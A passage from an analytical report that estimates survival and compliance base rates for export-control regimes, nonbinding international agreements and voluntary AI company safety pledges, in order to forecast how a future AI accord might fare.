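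Members make collective decisions by consensus, so one objection can block any of them, including changes to the list, the admission of new members and the choice of a chair. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, write that Wassenaar has no formal way to expel a member, and that a vote to remove one would fail anyway because some countries would oppose it. The MTCR has no secretariat. In 2010–11 and again in 2018–19 no government volunteered to chair it, so there was nobody to host the annual plenary, where members take their formal decisions.

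### Vetoes over sales and vetoes over rules

COCOM also worked by consensus and had no founding treaty, yet it was much stricter. It kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear items and goods with both civilian and military uses. For the most sensitive goods, a member that wanted to sell to a communist country had to ask the committee in Paris for an exception, and any other member could block the sale.

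At Wassenaar, any member can block a new rule, so a technology stays off the control list unless all members agree to add it. No member has a say over another's individual exports. Consensus therefore favours leaving the list as it is, whereas under COCOM it favoured restriction. Knowing that an AI accord decides by consensus would help a forecaster little unless they also knew what happens when members disagree.

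COCOM and Wassenaar differ partly because they have different members. COCOM's 17 members at the end were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, and their common adversary had been the Soviet Union. Russia, the main Soviet successor state, was a founding member of Wassenaar, whose controls don't name any country as a target.

### Members, and why none has left

| Arrangement | Period | Years to October 2026 | Members | Known departures |
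|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | January 1950 to 31 March 1994 | 44.2 | 17 at the end | None |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since spring 1975 | 51.4 | 48 | None |
| MTCR | Since 16 April 1987 | 39.5 | 35 | None |
| Wassenaar | Since July 1996 | 30.2 | 42 | None |

The three arrangements now running have grown a great deal. The MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group each began with seven governments, and Wassenaar began with 33. Together they have had very roughly 4,000 membership-years without a known exit. At the Ottawa Convention's exit rate of 0.12 percent a year, about five governments would have left.

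One likely reason is that a government gains little by leaving. Members can approve almost any export, and a government that left would lose its veto and its access to shared intelligence. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that India joined the MTCR in 2016 partly to show that its export controls were good enough for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China was among the states blocking its admission. Joining also gave India a veto over China's own application to the MTCR, pending since 2004. According to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, Italy had vetoed India's application the year before and dropped its objection after a "deal".

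Members use the same veto to keep countries out. Russia has not approved any EU or NATO member since Bulgaria joined the MTCR in 2004, although at least nine more EU countries have applied, and Türkiye has blocked Cyprus for years. Some countries outside the MTCR follow its guidelines anyway. NTI lists four official "adherents" (Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia), which have promised to apply the guidelines without having a vote, and China has also agreed to apply them.

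### One ending in 165 agreement-years

The four arrangements have operated for 165 agreement-years in total, counting the Nuclear Suppliers Group from its first meeting in 1975. Counting from 1978, when the group published its guidelines, would remove less than three years.

COCOM is the only one of the four that has ended, and it isn't clear whether its end was a failure. Its members agreed in 1993 to close it because the adversary it existed to contain had dissolved, and it shut on 31 March 1994. Wassenaar's founding document was adopted in July 1996, 27 months later and just over the two-year limit for counting a new agreement as a replacement. But governments had agreed in December 1995, within the limit, to create the new body, and COCOM's former members kept applying its lists at home in the meantime. The two bodies also differ so much in strictness and purpose that Wassenaar arguably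 didn't replace COCOM. It makes sense to calculate the survival rate both with COCOM counted as a failure and without.

Under the five-year test for dormancy, the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have counted as dormant for much of the 1980s, because its members held no plenary between 1978 and March 1991. But some of its work continued without meetings, as governments still applied its guidelines and several more adopted them. The group met again shortly before the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme made export controls urgent again, and in 1992 it added a list of dual-use goods and a much stricter condition on nuclear sales.

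| What is counted | Endings | Agreement-years | Annual ending rate (95% interval) | Ten-year survival (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM replaced by Wassenaar | 0 | 165 | 0.3% (0–1.8%) | 97% (83–100%) |
| COCOM failed | 1 | 165 | 0.6% (0.02–3.4%) | 94% (71–100%) |
| COCOM failed, and the nuclear group's 1978–91 gap counts as an ending | 2 | 152 | 1.3% (0.2–4.7%) | 88% (62–98%) |

Because the first row contains no endings, its figures use the same adjustment as before. The third row excludes the thirteen-year gap and counts the revived group as a new arrangement.

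Adding two similar bodies barely changes the result. The Zangger Committee interprets the NPT's rule on nuclear exports. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reproduces the committee's rules, which date from August 1974, and reports that the committee has 39 members and last amended its list in November 2025. The Australia Group (2025), which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, marked its fortieth anniversary in Sydney in July 2025. Including both brings the total to 259 agreement-years and, with COCOM counted as a failure, gives a ten-year survival rate of 96 percent.

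Four cases show little more than that these arrangements seldom end. All four lasted at least thirty years, but like the famous treaties, they are a sample biased toward survival. In October 1991 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on guidelines for exports of conventional weapons, mainly with the Middle East in mind. After the United States approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan the following year, China stopped attending the talks and the effort collapsed. Lists of export-control arrangements rarely include this attempt, although it most resembled an accord among the leading powers. Adding it as a second failure, after COCOM, lowers ten-year survival from 94 to 89 percent.

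The cases aren't independent either. Of the MTCR's 35 members, 33 also belong to Wassenaar, so a break between the same governments could damage several arrangements at once. Russia and Ukraine belong to all three surviving arrangements, and none dissolved or lost a member after the invasion of February 2022, which was a severe test of this kind. Russia kept the MTCR's chair until that October, although Brockmann and colleagues report that some coordination with Western members broke down completely.

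### Breaches, exceptions and reinterpretations

COCOM came closest to having a compliance record, because a member needed the committee's permission for the most sensitive sales. By the late 1970s members were submitting many hundreds of requests for exceptions a year, the United States most of all, and the committee turned down few of them. The approved sales complied with the rules, even though they sent listed technology to the countries COCOM was restricting. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States opposed such exceptions for the Soviet Union for most of a decade, so a sale that was allowed in 1978 could be blocked in 1981 without any change to the list.

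Governments also occasionally departed from the rules openly. During the Korean War, members adopted tighter controls for China than for the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain announced that it would no longer apply the extra controls on China. Most other members followed, and COCOM lasted another 37 years.

Companies committed the most famous breach. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, which could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the control equipment. The exporters had obtained a licence by describing the machines as a simpler model that didn't need COCOM's approval. An employee of the trading company that arranged the sale reported it to COCOM in late 1985, but the Japanese government at first accepted the firm's denials, and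 the case became public only in 1987. Norwegian police then found that companies in several other member countries had made similar sales.

The case shows how hard it would be to assign such a breach to a state. The Japanese government hadn't approved the sale of the real machines, but it had checked the application poorly and was slow to investigate, so the breach could be counted as noncompliance by Japan or only by Toshiba Machine. COCOM had no penalties of its own, so national governments imposed them. A Japanese court fined the firm and gave two of its executives suspended sentences, and the US Congress restricted business with both companies. People still disagree about how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, whose submarines had already been getting quieter.

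The hardest cases for the Nuclear Suppliers Group involve governments. Since 1992 its guidelines have said that members should sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities (the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises are exempt). India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, and its first nuclear test, in 1974, led to the group's creation. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the members agreed by consensus to exempt India from the rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way. The exemption waived the group's central condition, but it broke no rule because the members had all agreed to it.

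China reached a similar result for Pakistan without asking the group's permission. Pakistan is also outside the NPT and doesn't accept full inspection. When China joined the group in 2004, it was already helping to build reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, and the other members accepted that it could complete existing contracts. China later agreed to supply two more reactors there and said its earlier agreement covered them. The United States and others disputed this because China had not mentioned these reactors when it joined. China went on to build two larger ones near Karachi. International inspectors do have access to the reactors, so the breach, if it is one, is less dangerous than a secret sale. The group has never ruled on the matter and could hardly do so, because a ruling would need China's agreement.

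The American interpretation of the MTCR's drone rules is even harder to classify. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. US manufacturers had complained that the presumption of denial was handing the market to China, which isn't a member. Washington couldn't get the other members to change the guidelines, mainly because Russia objected, so it changed its own interpretation. Members of Congress and arms control experts criticised the decision, but the reaction abroad was muted. Brockmann and colleagues wrote in December 2022 that the Biden administration had kept the policy.

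Other decisions have strained the same rule. In 2021 the United States agreed to sell Australia Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry 500 kilograms for more than 1,000 kilometres. SIPRI (2021), a Swedish research institute, warned that this could weaken the norm against such transfers, but noted that the presumption against them isn't an outright ban. *Not One Without The Other* (2022), a policy brief from the Dutch think tank HCSS, concludes more bluntly that the MTCR has suffered from non-compliance "from outside and from within". The claim about non-compliance from within is difficult to test. Of the 13 states that exported new missiles with a range above 280 kilometres between 1987 and 2021, eight were members by 2022, but members can export such missiles without breaking the guidelines.

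### Why no compliance rate is possible

Outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate for these arrangements because they do not know how many export decisions governments have made or how many went against the guidelines. Governments exchange notices of refusals in confidence, and no public record covers all the applications they have approved.

Even if members published every licence, their compliance rate would depend on what the rule required. Suppose members receive 1,000 applications to export listed goods, refuse 900 and approve 100 on their own authority. They have complied in 90 percent of cases if the rule requires the other members' consent, as COCOM's did for the most sensitive goods, but may have complied in all 1,000 if it leaves each decision to the exporting government.

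Counting governments instead of licences doesn't give a reliable compliance rate either. If China is treated as the only one of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 48 members accused of breaking its central rule, the share accused is 2 percent. That count treats unexamined members as compliant and omits the members that agreed to the exception for India. Most members also have no reactors to sell. For an AI accord built on national export licensing, compliance is best recorded as "unknown", with the individual cases listed beside it.

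### Updates that Wassenaar could not agree on

Survival is therefore the only rate available for these arrangements, and it is a poor guide to whether members can still make important decisions. The clearest case is Wassenaar, where Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" to the control list since the 2022 invasion, according to *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (Helder, 2025).

That is not literally true. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports that new controls were adopted in the year of the invasion, on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) adds spacecraft that fly below orbit and technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) covers the latest plenary,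 held in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. Members updated the entries for lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Russia was one of the 42 members each time, so it let all these changes through.

The obstruction seems to have been selective, affecting the technologies most relevant to AI. There is no new control on advanced AI chips or quantum computers in any of the three statements. That is weak evidence by itself, because a chair speaking for all 42 members would be unlikely to list failed proposals. But the members' behaviour supports the same conclusion. From 2022, governments that wanted such controls introduced them on their own. The United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands tightened controls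 on chipmaking equipment in 2023, Spain introduced controls on quantum computers the same year, and Britain and Canada followed with quantum and chip controls in 2024. In September 2024 the United States began exempting many exports of these items from licensing if they went to countries with equivalent controls, which rewarded other countries for matching US controls.

Russia was not the only cause of this. The United States designed its 2022 chip rules against China and issued them without first getting agreement from its allies, some of whom had doubts about going so far. Even an arrangement without Russia would probably have needed long negotiations. Brockmann and colleagues found that the MTCR was slow to update mainly because it was difficult to define a fast-changing technology and agree on the risk, and that this remained the main reason after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

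Blocked decisions also left a gap in EU law, because the EU updates its common control list from decisions made in the export-control arrangements. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains how the EU filled it. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed adding blocked items once all member states had confirmed matching international commitments. The member states did so in May 2025, and that September the Commission adopted entries for quantum computers and very powerful chips, under a new number series for controls outside the consensus. A second group of entries took effect on 20 November 2026.

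The new chip entry shows how precise such a rule has to be. The first entry covered chips with a "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The second adds data-centre chips between 1,600 and 6,000 if they also have a performance density of at least 5.92:

performance density = total processing performance / relevant chip area in mm².

For example, a data-centre chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 mm² has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence. A chip with the same performance and an area of 400 mm² has a density of 5.0, so the new entry doesn't apply to it. Manufacturers can redesign chips to fall just below such limits, so members of an AI accord might have to revise thresholds every year or two. Under Wassenaar's rules, any one member could block each revision.

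The EU's solution still relies on Wassenaar for a common format and part of its legal basis. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* reports that the update includes extra commitments that EU countries have accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though the full membership hadn't agreed to them. Norway bases its list on the EU's, and Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that it will adopt the same changes, which would extend the controls beyond the EU.

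### Meeting without deciding much

By the five-year test, none of the three arrangements is dormant. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, told the NPT's review conference in May 2026 that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had held plenaries in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and had changed its lists after each. The changes appear to be small. In slides for the same conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) gave one example from 2025, a revised temperature range for turboexpanders, a type of gas-cooling turbine. After a five-year review of the rules on uranium enrichment, the members concluded in 2024 that no changes were necessary. This could mean the rules are mature or the members can't agree on larger changes, and their public statements don't show which.

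The MTCR shows fewer signs of activity. The last plenary in NTI's chronology took place in Rio de Janeiro in October 2023, and the only change to the list in April 2024 was to a technical note on iron alloys. The EU's 2025 update drew on decisions by all the main arrangements, including the MTCR. Its 2026 update drew on 2025 decisions by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but none by the MTCR. This suggests that the MTCR made no relevant changes in 2025, but it doesn't prove that the members have stopped working. Wassenaar's 2025 statement mentions continuing contacts with MTCR experts.

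Regular meetings may also be weak evidence that an arrangement is solving the problem it was meant to solve. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, count three states with cruise missiles in 1987, the year the MTCR began, and 23 in 2021. More states might have had them without the MTCR, and many of the 23 are allies that bought the missiles legally, so the increase doesn't show that the controls failed. But a survival rate of 97 percent is compatible with almost any degree of success.

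The consensus rule probably inflates the survival rate. Wassenaar's members can't expel Russia, and they would need its agreement to dissolve the arrangement formally. Those who want stricter rules can, with little effort, make them elsewhere and keep attending the plenaries. COCOM ended cleanly because all its members wanted it to. A forecaster can reasonably start above 90 percent for the chance that an AI accord of this type will still hold meetings in ten years. Wassenaar's record since 2022 supports a much lower starting estimate for the chance that its members will have agreed on new limits for the most advanced chips by then.

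## Nonbinding agreements and voluntary pledges

Unlike the export-control lists, most nonbinding agreements are not enforced through national law. If a government breaks one, its partners have no legal claim against it and can only complain or withhold something in return.

An agreement is nonbinding if the participants mean it to be, and they usually make this clear in the wording, using "will" or "intend to" where a treaty would use "shall". The governments that adopted the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 also stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

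Governments like nonbinding agreements because they are quick to make and need few approvals. A US president needs the Senate's consent for a treaty but can approve a nonbinding agreement alone. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) finds that such agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and the binding executive agreements that had been replacing treaties in US practice. Officials can also revise a nonbinding text without ratification, which suits a subject that changes quickly. The first AI accord among major powers could well be nonbinding.

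The same looseness makes it hard to date the end of a nonbinding agreement. A multilateral treaty has a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the original and records who joins and leaves. A nonbinding agreement often has neither a depositary nor an exit clause, so a government can stop taking part without giving notice. For example, the United States and Britain endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In February 2025, at a later summit in the same series, they rejected a statement that 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union accepted (Kirton 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). Neither country withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration, and it isn't obvious how it could have done so.

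Nobody keeps a full register of nonbinding agreements either. US law has required the government to report its more important nonbinding agreements to Congress only since 2023, so that list is much too new to use for estimating how often these agreements end.

### How summit promises get their scores

Compliance is better documented than survival, at least for promises leaders make at summits. The G7 Research Group, a network of students and academics based at the University of Toronto, has scored how well the G7 (seven large democracies and the European Union) keeps its promises every year since 1996. A sister group scores the promises of the G20, which also includes China, Russia, India and other large economies.

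The scorers first divide a summit's documents into separate commitments. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a commitment must be a distinct and fairly precise promise of future action that the leaders make together. "We pledge" counts, while "we welcome" and "we urge" do not. One sentence can contain several commitments, so a pledge to import less energy through conservation and new energy sources counts as two.

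A summit produces too many commitments to check them all, so the scorers choose important ones that together cover its main subjects. They may also consider whether members can make measurable progress within a year and whether reliable information is available. They chose 20 of 148 commitments (14 percent) from the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and 13 of 174 (7 percent) from the G20's 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro.

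Analysts then search public documents and news reports for about a year after the summit. They give each member +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The published percentage is

*P* = 50(*S* + 1),

where *S* is the average score. A government that has started work on every promise and finished none therefore gets 50 percent. One that has kept half its promises and started on the rest gets 75 percent.

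The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) reports 80 percent compliance with the summit's commitments, and the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) reports 70 percent. Both list every individual score, so readers can count how often members fully complied.

| Summit | Published score | Full compliance | Partial | Failure |
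|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7, Kananaskis 2025 | 80% | 66% (106 of 160) | 28% | 6% |
| G20, Rio 2024 | 70% | 50% (135 of 272) | 41% | 9% |

For forecasting, a G20 compliance score of 70 percent corresponds to a 50 percent chance that a member will fully keep a given promise. Outright failure is rare because many scores reflect partial compliance. The chance that a government will do at least something about its promise is 91 percent.

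### Averages by subject, and the latest fall

Across all subjects and years, compliance averages 78 percent for the G7 and 71 percent for the G20. The table's G20 figures by subject come from Kirton's *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (2026), which covers 447 assessments of summits since 2008. The G7 figures come from *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit in Évian.

| Subject | G7 | G20 |
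|---|---|---|
| Energy | 85% | 71% |
| Climate | 74% | 70% |
| Trade | 70% | 67% |
| Macroeconomic policy | | 81% |
| Digital policy | | 75% |
| Crime and corruption | | 60% |
| Regional security | | 48% |
| All subjects | 78% | 71% |

The figure for regional security comes from a single assessment, so it is weak evidence of how governments treat security promises in general. This limits forecasts for an AI accord, which would probably have more in common with security than with macroeconomic policy. The averages also combine periods with very different compliance rates. *G7 France* reports that G7 compliance on trade was 52 percent for 1975–2003 and 78 percent for 2004–2024.

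The most recent G7 and G20 compliance scores are lower than those just before them. Kananaskis scored 80 percent, while the five G7 summits from 2020 to 2024 all scored between 90 and 96 percent. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* gave 85 percent for 2023, 15 points above Rio. Because so few commitments are assessed each year, the choice of commitments could account for some of the difference.

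The United States had by far the lowest score for Rio, at 27 percent. It failed on 8 of the 13 commitments, accounting for nearly a third of the 25 failures among all members. President Biden had accepted these commitments two months before leaving office, and most of the scoring period fell under President Trump. On the Kananaskis commitments, which Trump accepted himself, the United States scored 73 percent, the same as France. The change of president is the obvious explanation for the gap, though two summits with different commitments aren't enough to prove it. Leaving out the United States would raise the Rio average only from 70 to 72 percent, so other governments also did much less than they had promised.

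### The criticism that easy promises raise the score

The individual Kananaskis results partly support this criticism. All eight members got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", for being "determined to enhance border management and enforcement", and for promoting investment in quantum technology. A large government would find it hard to fail at any of these. The lowest score, 31 percent, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets with a set of minimum criteria, one of the few commitments that named a specific product.

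Burton (2016), a member of the research group, tested the criticism in *Do Ambitious G7 Commitments Secure Less Compliance?* She rated the ambition of 108 commitments from six summits between 2010 and 2015. Her four-point scale distinguished actions under a government's direct control, such as increasing aid, from outcomes beyond it, such as faster economic growth. Ambition and compliance had a correlation of −0.78. Compliance was lowest for the 2010 summit, the most ambitious of the six, and highest for the 2015 summit, the least ambitious.

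Burton doesn't make clear whether she calculated the correlation across the 108 commitments or the six summit averages. It would be overwhelming evidence if it came from 108 data points but only suggestive if it came from six, because six points would produce a correlation at least that strong by chance about 7 percent of the time. She also cautions that other things changed over the period, including the summit agendas.

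Under the scoring manual, a government can also get credit for an action it would have taken anyway, because scorers don't require proof that the summit caused it. Like Kyoto's perfect compliance record, the scores therefore don't measure depth. They are a reasonable base rate for whether governments will act in line with a general declaration, but they are almost certainly too high for an accord that asks governments to stop something profitable.

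### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in a nonbinding agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the material, and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the others lifted sanctions. The Obama administration avoided a treaty partly because the Senate would not have approved it.

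At first, inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits. Iran slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and corrected this both times. The Trump administration certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017. But Trump considered the deal too weak and too short, and on 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving and would restore its sanctions. The deal had no withdrawal clause, so he didn't have to wait out a notice period.

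Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Iran argued that the deal entitled it to stop meeting its commitments if the others restored sanctions. The European participants disputed this, so the parties disagree about when Iran's noncompliance began. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and that September UN sanctions returned at the request of Britain, France and Germany.

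| Possible end of the deal | Date | Years after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| United States leaves | 8 May 2018 | 2.8 |
| Iran exceeds the uranium limit | 1 July 2019 | 4.0 |
| UN sanctions return | 28 September 2025 | 10.2 |
| UN provisions would have ended on schedule | 18 October 2025 | 10.3 |

The deal formally lasted just over ten years, but for practical purposes 2018 or 2019 is a much better end date. A question asked in July 2015 about whether it would still formally exist in ten years would have resolved as yes, even though American aircraft had bombed the sites it covered three weeks earlier.

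Making the Iran nuclear deal a binding treaty would probably have delayed the American exit but not prevented it, since Trump also left the INF Treaty, which was binding and required six months' notice. The Iran deal also shows that a good compliance record may not protect an agreement, because inspectors were checking Iran's compliance and it was the United States that left.

### The presidential nuclear initiatives

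In September 1991, with the Soviet Union falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) from surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The pledges were unsigned and included no inspections, while START I had taken nine years of intermittent talks.

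The two sides carried out many of the pledges quickly. By mid-1992 the United States had completed its withdrawals, and Russia had brought the Soviet tactical weapons in other former republics back to its own territory. These nuclear reductions covered thousands of warheads and were among the largest of the period.

It is much less certain that Russia then destroyed all the warheads it had promised to destroy. In 2004 a senior US official said that Russia had mostly, but not entirely, kept its promises. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the pledges were acts of goodwill, not obligations. Without inspections, outsiders can't establish whether Russia destroyed all the warheads. In 2023 Russia said it had moved some tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, which was at least against the spirit of the original withdrawals.

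Neither government has formally cancelled the pledges, so they have now outlasted START I, the INF Treaty and New START. The five-year test for dormancy works poorly here because the two governments never set up meetings or reports under the initiatives. It would classify the pledges as dormant from the 1990s onwards, even though American surface ships and attack submarines still carry no nuclear weapons. A better test for pledges of this kind is whether the promised restraint continues.

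### The Basel accords

The Basel accords are the best example of a nonbinding agreement that governments have turned into law. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed in 1988 on how much capital international banks should hold to absorb losses. The basic rule was

capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

The 1988 Basel Accord required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets, with company loans counted in full and home mortgages counted at half. A bank with 1,000 in company loans and 1,000 in mortgages had risk-weighted assets of 1,500, so it needed capital of 120. The Basel Committee has no legal authority over its members, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of the rule.

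The committee issued a second accord in 2004 and a third in 2010, after the financial crisis had exposed gaps in the second. Basel's survival rate therefore depends heavily on whether a replacement counts as an ending. If Basel is treated as one continuing arrangement, it has had no endings in 38 years, and its ten-year survival rate is 88 percent with the usual half-ending adjustment. If the second and third accords each ended the one before, it has had two endings, and the rate falls to 59 percent.

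Since 2012 the committee has sent teams to compare members' laws with the agreed text, and it publishes the resulting grades. Most jurisdictions have received one of the top two grades, "compliant" or "largely compliant". In 2014 the European Union received the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", and remained a member. Members have had more trouble meeting deadlines. They agreed on the last part of the third accord in 2017 and planned to apply it from 2022, then postponed the start by a year because of the pandemic. The European Union applied most of it in 2025, and at the end of that year the United States still had no final rule.

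The Basel banking standards have advantages that an AI accord might lack. National supervisors can inspect banks, and investors and foreign regulators may distrust a bank that falls short of the standards, so each government has its own reasons to comply.

### A rough survival rate

The Iran deal, the presidential initiatives, Basel and the Helsinki Final Act, whose participants still meet, have together operated for 135 agreement-years. If only the Iran deal counts as having ended, an estimated 0.7 percent of such agreements end each year and 93 percent survive ten years, with a 95 percent interval for ten-year survival of 66 to almost 100 percent. Dating the end of the Iran deal to 2018 instead of 2025 lowers the ten-year survival estimate by only one percentage point.

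The choice of which agreements to count affects the survival rate more. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors, and the deal collapsed after about eight years. Adding it to the sample lowers ten-year survival to 87 percent. Nobody can add the many declarations that governments have forgotten, because no one recorded when that happened. The survival rate for nonbinding agreements is the least reliable of the four regime types.

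### What Nyarko's study of US agreements measures

People sometimes cite Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) to argue that less formal agreements don't last as long. Nyarko examined 7,966 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He used survival analysis, which can account for agreements still in force when the study period ended. He counted an agreement as over when it dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of current agreements. Treaties were less likely than executive agreements to drop out in any given year, even after he controlled for factors such as which president was in office.

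The study compares treaties with executive agreements, which differ in domestic procedure but bind the United States equally under international law. In American law, a "treaty" is an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved. An executive agreement either goes through Congress as ordinary legislation or rests on the president's own authority. Because both forms are binding, the study doesn't bear directly on nonbinding agreements and can't show how long a summit declaration or the Iran deal would last.

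How much of the difference Senate approval explains is also unclear, because presidents may send the Senate the agreements they already expect to last. Koremenos (2019), in a response, notes that Nyarko uses an agreement's lifespan as a proxy for its durability. This can mislead, because an agreement that ends on schedule after five years has served its full term, while another may stay on the list for decades after both sides have stopped using it.

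The study is most useful for forecasting an AI accord once a forecaster knows the accord is binding and the United States is a party. Senate approval is then a modest reason to raise the estimated chance that the accord survives.

### Promises about AI

States have made some AI pledges, but researchers have most closely examined those made by companies. Only the first two rows below cover agreements between states.

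| Promise | Made by | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit commitments on AI, from 2018 | States | 92% on four assessments |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | States | No compliance score |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | 54% on average |
| Seoul safety commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | At least 12 published a safety framework |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | One company | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
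| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, with the US president | Too recent to judge |

The G7's 92 percent compliance on AI is above its overall average of 78 percent, but the commitments required little. In 2019, for instance, leaders scored 100 percent for a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". Kirton also finds that the emphasis has moved away from risks. Of the 24 AI commitments leaders made in 2018, 21 dealt with risks, compared with only 8 of the much larger number they made at Kananaskis in 2025. The two Kananaskis AI commitments scored so far, both at 88 percent, concern helping small businesses adopt AI and using it in energy systems.

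The 2023 White House commitments were promises by companies to one government. Seven firms signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on capabilities and limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

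The 16 companies averaged 54 percent, with scores ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI down to 13 percent for Apple. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores. The companies averaged only 17 percent on security for model weights, and 11 of them scored zero on it.

These figures measure public proof of compliance, which may differ a good deal from compliance itself. A company got a zero if the researchers did not find enough evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. Some signatories also barely develop their own models, so the promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. The true rate could be well above 54 percent. But some indicators, such as whether a company "advances" privacy, are easy to satisfy. Because the scale gives no credit for partial work, the 54 percent is best compared with the G7's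 66 percent rate of full compliance, not the published 80 percent.

Several people who spoke to the AI policy publication Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* still considered the pledges a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds, which each company could set for itself. At least 12 of the 20 (60 percent) had published a framework by late 2025, some of them after the deadline. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries, and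 the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Those criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score low without having broken its promise.

Anthropic had gone further on its own in September 2023, when it pledged to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge about two years and five months later, in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic didn't need anyone's consent and announced the change openly, so the case counts as a withdrawal rather than a breach.

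This case is better evidence about one-sided pledges in a competitive industry than about how quickly an AI accord would fail. A company that pauses alone can expect its rivals to continue, but an accord between states would be meant to restrain the rivals too, as Gorbachev's reply to Bush did in 1991.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump was to name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026,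 *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*).

Despite its name, this isn't an AI accord in the sense used here, because the United States is the only state involved. It had existed for eight days by 7 October, so it had no compliance record to assess. Compliance should be easier to check than for many of the 2023 promises, since outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is and who sits on the committee.

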